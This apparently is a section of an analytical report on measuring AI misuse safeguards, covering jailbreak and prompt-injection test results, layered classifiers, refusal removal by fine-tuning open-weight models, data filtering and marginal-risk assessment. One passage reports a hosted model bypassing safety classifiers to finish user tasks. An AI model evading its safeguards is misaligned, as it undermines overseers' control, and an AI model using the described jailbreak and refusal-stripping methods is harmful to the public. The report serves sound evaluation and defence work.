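A third company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects. It got useful answers on two of the dual-use subjects and none of the harmful ones.

A professional team at 10a Labs sent 6,700 prompts and did not find a way through the safeguards. This result is better read as a measure of the effort that failed than as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed. If the prompts were a random sample of everything attackers might try, the success rate would be below about one in 2,200, with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and one who finds an approach that works will repeat it.

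Deciding whether a safeguard has been broken also takes judgement. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that in every case Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. Four still ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help. That may be true, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

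### Success per number of attempts

Attackers can try again, so testers often report how many succeed within a given number of attempts. As in tests of capability, a small chance of success per attempt grows with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a 7% chance per attempt would mean a 52% chance of at least one success in ten.

The best-known figure of this kind dates from November 2025, when Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. It comes from developers' own reports on prompt injection, so it doesn't measure how often would-be criminals get what they ask for, although people sometimes read it that way. In prompt injection, an attacker usually hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent follows them while working for an innocent user, whereas in misuse the user is the attacker. Both attacks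 test whether a model can be manipulated, but a developer may defend well against one and badly against the other.

The 2026 figures for prompt injection vary widely between models. Gray Swan tested models on 1,804 attacks chosen from public competitions because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate at fifteen attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The 2025 figure came from a different benchmark, so the two years can't be compared as a trend. The Claude models also had their ordinary filters on, while Anthropic is unsure what protections the others had.

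These attacks were fixed, but a real attacker adapts. Gray Swan also trained automated attackers on 40 coding scenarios and ran them against Fable 5.1 on the same scenarios, 200 times per scenario. It repeated the tests with extra probes to detect injected instructions.

| Attacker | Extra probes | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
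| Original | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has a failure rate of 0.7% within ten attempts on one test, but on another an attacker breaks 36 of 40 scenarios even with the extra probes on. Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on their target and would risk detection over 200 attempts. That is fair, but it makes a success rate close to useless without a description of the attacker.

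The table also shows that treating attempts as independent can mislead. At a success rate of 2.05% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would break about 98% of scenarios, or 39 of the 40, but the attacker broke only 18. Its successes clustered in scenarios with weak defences, while the other 22 scenarios held through all 200 attempts.

Comparing developers is even harder. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic publishes success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts, whereas OpenAI reports resistance to attempted jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). Both measures are reasonable, but results on one cannot be converted into results on the other.

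### Time, skill and speed of repair

Testers can also record how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. In its first trends report, from December 2025, it said it had found one in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier.

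That improvement is real but limited to some harms. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a limited set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The speaker attributes the difference to money and effort rather than to more capable models. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate figure for each harm in the threat model, and shouldn't treat a good result in biology as evidence of protection against fraud.

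Hours of expert time are a useful measure of safeguards only while experts have to search for jailbreaks themselves. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers with such software may be limited mainly by how many requests they can send before the developer notices and bans them.

A single number of hours also doesn't measure what the attacker gains. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on the sum of four scores: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets an overall rating of zero, whatever its other scores. The rating can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the model doesn't change.

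The time it takes to repair a weakness also matters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the model was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the government's order.

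The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block the next one. The 19 days also don't measure how long customers could have misused the weakness, because the model was offline for nearly all of that time. To measure that period, an assessor would need to know when the first attacker found the weakness. A developer can only start on a repair once somebody reports the problem or monitoring reveals it, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has no reason to report it.

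### Legitimate requests refused by mistake

Anthropic says that the new classifier from the June repair flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that it knew were probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A wide margin makes the filters harder for attackers to get around, but it also gets in the way of legitimate users.

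Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Developers should therefore report wrongful refusals alongside missed attacks, for the same version and settings. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through its programming interface, and 0.34% on its consumer site. But it ran those tests without the classifiers that customers encounter, so the figures reflect only the model and its instructions, and leave out any legitimate requests that the classifiers would block. In separate tests of the classifiers, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive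 coding than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5.

### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose a model has three layers of safeguards and each, tested alone, misses 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer. If the layers fail independently, the second stops 90 of those and the third stops nine of the remaining ten, so one attack succeeds, or 0.1%. But if all three layers miss the same attacks, the second and third stop none of the 100, and all 100 succeed, or 10%.

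The three layers have the same individual scores in both cases, so no amount of testing them one at a time will show which case applies. Testers need to know what share of the attacks that beat one layer also beat the next. If that share is 50% for both later layers, 25 attacks in 1,000 succeed, which is 25 times the optimistic figure. (The section on combining the findings takes up safety cases that rely on such numbers.)

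Developers tend to argue that their safeguards are independent by pointing to how they are designed. After a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5, Anthropic answered, according to SecurityWeek, that its classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them. This is a good reason to think that one layer's failure won't cause another's, but a weaker reason to think that the layers miss different attacks, since a request that looks harmless may get past all of them. The layers also enforce the same policy, so they are all designed to let through anything it allows.

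Running the same attack with and without a safeguard layer gives better evidence. In the prompt-injection tests above, adding probes to Fable 5.1 cut the rate of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05% with the original attacker, and from 56.87% to 12.80% with the stronger one. Both rates fell to about 22% of their original levels. For Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger attacker's success rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%, or about 81% of its original level.

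Probes removed more than three-quarters of the successful attacks on one model and less than a fifth on the other. Those shares should have been about the same if the probes were equally good for both models and failed independently of the model. Sonnet 5 may have already resisted the crude attacks that probes are good at catching, which left mainly attacks that beat both the model and the probes. Nobody could have predicted the difference from a single score for the probes.

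One safeguard can weaken another. Fable 5.1's cyber classifier, which filters for cyber misuse, appears to have exposed some users to prompt injection. In the test with the original attacker, it sent 95% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the requests that triggered the classifier may have been harder to defend against, and the hand-over made no difference on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

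It found a similar effect for misuse. In an automated audit, Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse when it could hand requests over to older models, because those models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. The 10% in the worked example is therefore a worst case only if no layer makes another less effective.

### One model released as two products

Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos 5.1, which it offers to vetted people and organisations. This pair is the best case for assessing capability and safeguards separately.

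Anthropic measured the model's cyber capability once, using Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. In one test, the model fully succeeded at writing exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%), compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. To assess what a member of the public would get, Anthropic considered Fable 5.1, whose classifiers fired consistently across the cyber capability tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8. The company therefore concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and gives attackers no uplift over it.

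Since the two products have the same weights, any difference between them must come from what surrounds the weights. One measurement of capability serves both, and a developer that changes only a classifier needs to retest the safeguards but not the model. A combined score would show that Fable 5.1 is about as useful to a hacker as Opus 4.8, but not that the classifiers are the only reason.

The comparison is slightly confounded because Mythos 5.1 still has its refusal training. When Anthropic tested whether the model could run a deceptive influence campaign, the ordinary version refused, so the company used a variant trained to refuse less. That variant scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two simulated campaigns.

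The equivalence with Opus 4.8 also holds only for people whom the classifiers stop. Anyone who got past them would be using the model that wrote 245 exploits. If two hosted models have safeguards that each miss one attack in 1,000, but one model can barely write an exploit and the other does it almost every time, the risks are very different. Testers can measure the miss rate without knowing a model's capability, but they can't judge how much risk that rate leaves. Anthropic evidently reasons this way, since Fable 5.1's greater cyber capability led it to give that model a wider safety margin than Opus 5.

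### Where capability and safeguards affect each other

Attackers can also use AI models. In one of its own tests, Anthropic had a language model with no safeguards attack Fable 5.1, with up to 400 calls for each harmful task. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. That result depends on the attacking model, and a more capable one may succeed more often. Gray Swan's stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the success rate from 9.26% to 56.87% against the same defences. A test of safeguards can therefore become outdated when attackers get a more capable model, even if the safeguards have not changed.

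A hosted model can also work around its own safeguards. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found cases in which the new model bypassed safety classifiers, apparently to finish what a user had asked for. This behaviour and related lapses appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The behaviour would be more worrying in a model that was better at bypassing classifiers.

Better models also help the defence. Anthropic uses automated attackers to generate training examples for its classifiers, so improving those attackers should improve the classifiers. Whether the defence gains more than the attack probably depends on which side has the better model and which spends more.

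The other difficulty comes from dual-use fields, where attackers and defenders use the same skills. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report how, falls into the high-risk group. It differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission, and a filter usually can't determine either from the request. Fable 5's classifiers are therefore designed to block penetration testing for everybody.

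Developers can distinguish more finely between requests to allow and requests to block, but this introduces new mistakes. Fable 5.1 lets users look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. It therefore also blocks security researchers who have legitimate reasons to check a compiled program.

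The safeguards also reduce performance well outside security work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, TechSpot reports Anthropic's own scores as 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two have identical weights, so Fable's stricter safeguards probably explain the gap of about five points. On cybersecurity tasks, public users get roughly the performance of Opus 4.8. To compensate, Anthropic gives vetted defenders the version with looser safeguards, so the initial account check has to distinguish defenders from attackers, which the filters can't do.

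## Judging what changes when the weights are published

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. If Anthropic published those weights, people who downloaded them could run the model without either product's filters, on machines that Anthropic can't monitor. The model would still have its refusal training, which is part of the weights, and would still lack anything it had never learned. An assessor has to judge how easily users could remove the refusals or teach the model what it lacks by altering the weights.

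### Which safeguards survive

Once the weights are published, a criminal who wants ransomware no longer needs an account, so nobody checks who he is and there is no account to ban. The developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily turn them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Nobody else has a record of his conversations, so nobody can notice if he spreads the work over several weeks.

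The developer also loses the ability to correct mistakes by withdrawing a model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI can publish a safer version, but it can't make anybody delete the old one. Tse and colleagues note that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, while a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

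Researchers can still partly trace where a model has gone. Casper and colleagues describe ways to infer from a model's weights alone which model it was derived from, and to identify copies by watermarks in the weights. An investigator might use these techniques to find out which model a criminal had used. They don't prevent the crime or show how many other people are attempting it.

### How long refusal training lasts

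Anyone who has the weights can tamper with refusal training, by training the model further or interfering with its internal workings.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its help was. They kept the highest score among the versions whose results on a general-knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth.

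All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74, including five with defences against tampering. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, so the larger models were no harder to alter.

The limit on lost knowledge matters because, without it, the researchers produced a version of one model, Qwen3-8B, that complied readily but whose knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model would be of little use to a criminal. Because the limit still allows a model to lose up to a tenth of its score, "no loss of ability" would slightly overstate the finding.

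Two of the nine methods were ordinary training on harmless data, and both also weakened refusals. A company that adapts a model for customer service might therefore undo some of its safeguards without meaning to.

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One defence, TAR, lowered one model's worst score by 0.12 in a version its inventors had published, but that version got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Results were better against a deliberately weakened attack. Another defence, Booster, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 in that test, so a defence may stop someone who makes only a half-hearted attempt.

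Test results also depend on who does the testing. Casper and colleagues observe that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. An assessor should rely on the other researchers' results.

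People share altered models, so how long refusal training lasts after release depends on the most skilled person willing to publish an altered copy.

### From one model to a range of versions

Testers of a hosted model examine the version the developer serves. When the weights are public, people can modify the model, so the assessor has to estimate the most dangerous version that anyone in the threat model could make. That person might remove the refusals, train the model on new subjects, connect it to other software or merge it with another model.

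*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models as released with the same models without their safeguards. It scored each model by multiplying its rate of compliance with dangerous biology requests by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The main comparison used five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

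Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%.

Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of requests before alteration and 95% afterwards. The smallest model's combined score rises from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The released versions look almost equally safe, but alteration adds about 0.5 to the smallest model's score and about 0.8 to the largest's, so testing only the released version is more misleading for more capable models.

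The scores are rough. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the same biology questions right, so the smallest model's 55% represents little knowledge. Its true gap is probably smaller than 0.5, which would make the growth with size steeper. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the measure overstates the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. They found the same pattern in a second family of models, Qwen 2.5, but neither family had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

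This result supports assessing capability and safeguards separately. Each was measured with its own test, and altering the safeguards changed only the safeguard figure. The result also shows that this figure is of little use once the weights are published, because an attacker can largely choose it.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst version

Removing refusals reveals what a model already knows, but someone might also teach it more through further training. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it, using the company's best training methods. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the test, which simulated an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

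They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it further on specialist problems and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On long written questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the biology version beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, it and o3 were about equal on average.

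In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out a whole operation, and no model succeeded on any of them without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which more hacking practice might not fix.

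OpenAI compares such results with a threshold it calls High. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. This contributed to the decision to publish. (The next section takes up OpenAI's comparison with other open models.)

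This is the right experiment to run before publishing weights, and OpenAI spent far more on it than most criminals could. One weakness of the experiment as evidence of a worst case is that much of the reassurance comes from comparing the model with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. If OpenAI rated o3 too leniently, it also judged the open-weight model too leniently.

The other weakness is that the experiment's result can become outdated. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools simple, and that restoring material left out of the original training might have produced larger gains. An attacker in 2027 can start from the same weights with better data, tools and training methods. The experiment therefore sets a minimum for the worst case, and the worst case can become more severe for as long as people keep copies of the weights.

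A developer can't add safeguards to an open-weight model after publishing it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of these models to respond, before release, to lower capability scores than they would for a hosted model, leaving a wider margin below the dangerous score.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the knowledge it was trained to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues, at AISI and the research organisation EleutherAI, tested whether a model would be harder to modify for misuse if it had never learnt the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For all but one model, they filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon.

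Their filter first searched every document for words from a list. The strictest version removed any document containing at least two of these words, which cut 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training. A less strict version, used for the final phase, had a small language model check the suspect documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

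The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored at chance level on biology questions they had to answer without a list of options. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this training substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Training on harmless text quickly undid those added defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

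Running 10,000 steps costs very little. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the bigger obstacle is finding good training material, since the harmless stand-in documents and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to develop. That obstacle could stop a lone amateur, but once one group has assembled such a collection, it can share it, as people already share altered models.

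The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about facts, so we can't infer from the results that filtering would protect a frontier model. The results do show that missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge, which is an advance on everything TamperBench tested.

### Why filtering seemed to do little in gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing some harmful content and cutting several collections of biology text roughly in half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing. gpt-oss then did about as well as o4-mini at biology, though it should have done worse if the filtering had worked.

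This result can be reconciled with *Deep Ignorance* because the two groups filtered their data differently. A fact that appears in 1,000 documents still appears in about 500 after a developer halves the collection, which is plenty for a large model to learn from. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* was designed to leave almost none. *Deep Ignorance* also made a more controlled comparison, because O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without filtering, while gpt-oss and o4-mini were separate products that may have differed in many ways.

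The OpenAI result is good evidence that light filtering achieves little, but it is almost no evidence about heavy filtering, which hasn't been tested on a large model. Casper and colleagues note that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more extensive filtering, and that nobody knows how far a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. They add that developers often don't disclose how much they filtered. An assessor who doesn't know the amount can learn very little from a developer's statement that it "filtered the training data".

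### Information supplied at the time of use

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. With this help, the filtered models did well. A further defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of a dangerous subject, stopped them from using the summaries. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

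O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if a search engine can find the answer, because a person could use the search engine directly. This is partly right, but their questions came with the right passage attached, and a novice has to find it. In the laboratory trial of 2025, people with full internet access still asked for the wrong DNA fragments. If a model can search well for a novice, it could provide real uplift even in a subject it wasn't trained on.

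It is unclear whether a model can use search to make up for knowledge filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders, and that the same may hold for models, but they know of no direct test on large models. Until someone runs one, evaluators should give a filtered model a search tool and relevant documents before concluding that it lacks a capability.

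### A safeguard that works by removing capability

Data filtering is hard to place in an assessment that treats capability and safeguards separately. Developers filter data to prevent misuse, which makes filtering a safeguard. But evaluators are supposed to measure capability with the safeguards off, and they can't switch this one off, so the capability score already includes its effect.

An assessor can easily count a filter's effect twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfiltered model completes 60% of the tasks in a test and the filtered one completes 15%. The filter has removed three-quarters of the capability. An assessor who records a capability of 15% and then also credits the filter with stopping three-quarters of misuse will arrive at under 4%, when the correct figure is 15%.

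The simplest remedy is to classify a measure by how it works. If it changes what the model can do for a competent attacker, it belongs under capability, whatever the developer calls it. The assessor should then test it as a capability, which includes trying to train the missing knowledge back in. If a filter succeeds, the developer can argue that the model is unable to help with the misuse.

Once a model's weights are published, its capabilities and safeguards can mostly be assessed together. The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply, refusal training lasts only until somebody shares an altered copy, and the effect of filtering the training data is counted as missing capability. Assessors still have to measure how capable the model becomes after an attacker has worked on it. This is simpler than assessing the layers of safeguards around a hosted model, but the result depends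 more on the threat model, because only some actors have the data and expertise to restore a missing skill.

Filtering also works for only some harms. It seems suited to specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. Casper and colleagues report that it has not worked well against toxic language, and that its value is uncertain where harmful and beneficial skills are closely connected, as with hacking and defending against hackers. Filtering would probably not prevent the fraud crew's false invoice, since writing a convincing business letter requires no rare knowledge.

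Where data filtering works, it removes the knowledge for every user. The provider of a hosted model could train it on filtered data and then give vetted scientists a version connected to a database of the missing material. With a published model, a vaccine researcher who needs that material has to supply it himself, and an attacker can do the same.

### What assessors can't yet measure

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight models, in five areas: training data, training methods, tests that involve tampering, staged release, and tracking models after release. The testing problems affect an assessor most directly. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for an attacker's effort and variously count steps, tokens, computing and working time, so a defence may look durable by one measure and weak by another.

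Researchers also do not know which kinds of tampering an evaluator must try and which would only repeat what another had shown. Most tests focus on further training, but other changes can also weaken safeguards, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware. A set of tests that is affordable for one model becomes very expensive to run on the thousands of altered versions already online.

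Few developers report testing their models with hostile training before release. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had published such results. Developers that report only how often the released model refuses are describing the version a serious attacker is least likely to use.

### What the largest models cost to run

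Published weights are of little use to someone who can't run them. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in total, and their toolkit could not remove the model's safeguards on that hardware. They had to write separate software for a compressed version of the model, and they could use only one of their two methods on it.

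That obstacle would stop most people, but a research group with a single large computer overcame it, and an attacker needs only one such group to share its altered model. Those who receive the model still need hardware or a host to run it, but the cost becomes less of a barrier as small models improve. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

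### The benefits, and releasing in stages

Anyone deciding whether to publish weights also has to consider the benefits, which an assessment of misuse doesn't measure. Some safety research requires access to a model's internal workings, which hosted services rarely give. Hossain and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues could run their experiments only because developers had published the weights. Tse and colleagues also mention that published weights let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and run them on site where sensitive data must not leave the building.

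A hospital, for instance, can use a downloaded model on patient records without sending them to anyone. The privacy that protects those patients is the same privacy that hides a criminal's conversations, so a developer can't offer one without the other. (Openness can also help people who defend against attacks, which the section on resilience covers.)

Staged release is meant to keep most of these benefits while delaying the publication of the weights, which can't be undone. The developer might first let a small group test the model, then offer it as a hosted service, perhaps letting customers train their own versions on the developer's computers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues argue that this lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans. Meanwhile, the developer can also repeat its capability tests with any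 methods outsiders have discovered.

A hosted period with no sign of trouble is weaker evidence about misuse than about capability, because people who want to avoid being watched can wait until they can download the weights. Releasing a model in stages also helps only if the developer is prepared to stop before publishing the weights. If it has announced a publication date and customers are counting on it, evidence of a problem may come too late to change the decision.

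Some intermediate forms of release would let the developer permanently keep some control over the model. A developer could publish most of a model and run the rest on its own servers, make the model run only on approved hardware, or publish it in an encrypted form that works only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues consider all three immature. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the part that the developer holds back, and splitting the model slows it down. Approved hardware would be hard to provide across such a varied market, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

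## Comparing the model with what is already available

Publishing a model's weights adds less risk if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be large.

To estimate how much risk a new model adds, an assessor has to choose a baseline to compare it with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice can change the estimate a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals complete some attack 2% of the time without AI, 6% with the best model now available and 7% with a new one. The new model adds one percentage point compared with the best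 available model, and five compared with no AI.

### Six steps, applied to software flaws

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models. One of its examples, automated detection of software flaws, is close to the earlier threat model of a criminal looking for flaws in open-source software.

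1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor names the harm, how somebody would cause it, and who might try. Here the actors range from lone hackers to states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
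3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, put several layers of protection around it, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these used open models.
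5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Researchers had already used language models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzer, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically favour attackers.

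Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but people can train an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the trained model. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

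The low rating for software flaws applies to the models of February 2024. An assessor can reuse most of the second and third steps, since they describe the world without the model, but has to redo the fourth step for every release. The assessor also needs to revisit the sixth step, because it depends on a forecast of who will have the better tools.

### What the method settled

The six steps help explain why people debating openness had been addressing different questions. In biology, one study found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and critics replied that the information was already on the internet. Both claims can be true, because the study's finding is about what a model can do and the critics' reply is about what it adds to existing sources.

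Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They said these six were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, though not necessarily wrong. Incomplete studies are also insufficient to show that open models had not increased it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a "high-level consensus" that assessors should judge greater openness by its marginal risk, relative to closed models and other technology. This was real progress because it meant that neither an open model's potential to help a criminal nor the presence of some of its answers in a library was enough to settle the assessment.

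People agreed on the question but still disagree about the answer. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) describes one camp that wants to restrict open models and another that thinks a wider range of policies would reduce the marginal risks while keeping the benefits. The method can't settle this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and covers only harms somebody has already thought of. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

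### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

One of the better comparisons is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the hosted models that had done about as well. It measured how far the open-weight models lagged by the difference in release dates.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the eight hardest typically need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

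At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test used simulated networks. AISI gives the most detail on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading model for cybersecurity.

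AISI estimates the lag from these results at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range is for the best open model on each kind of test. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network must have been longer than seven months, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the leaders.

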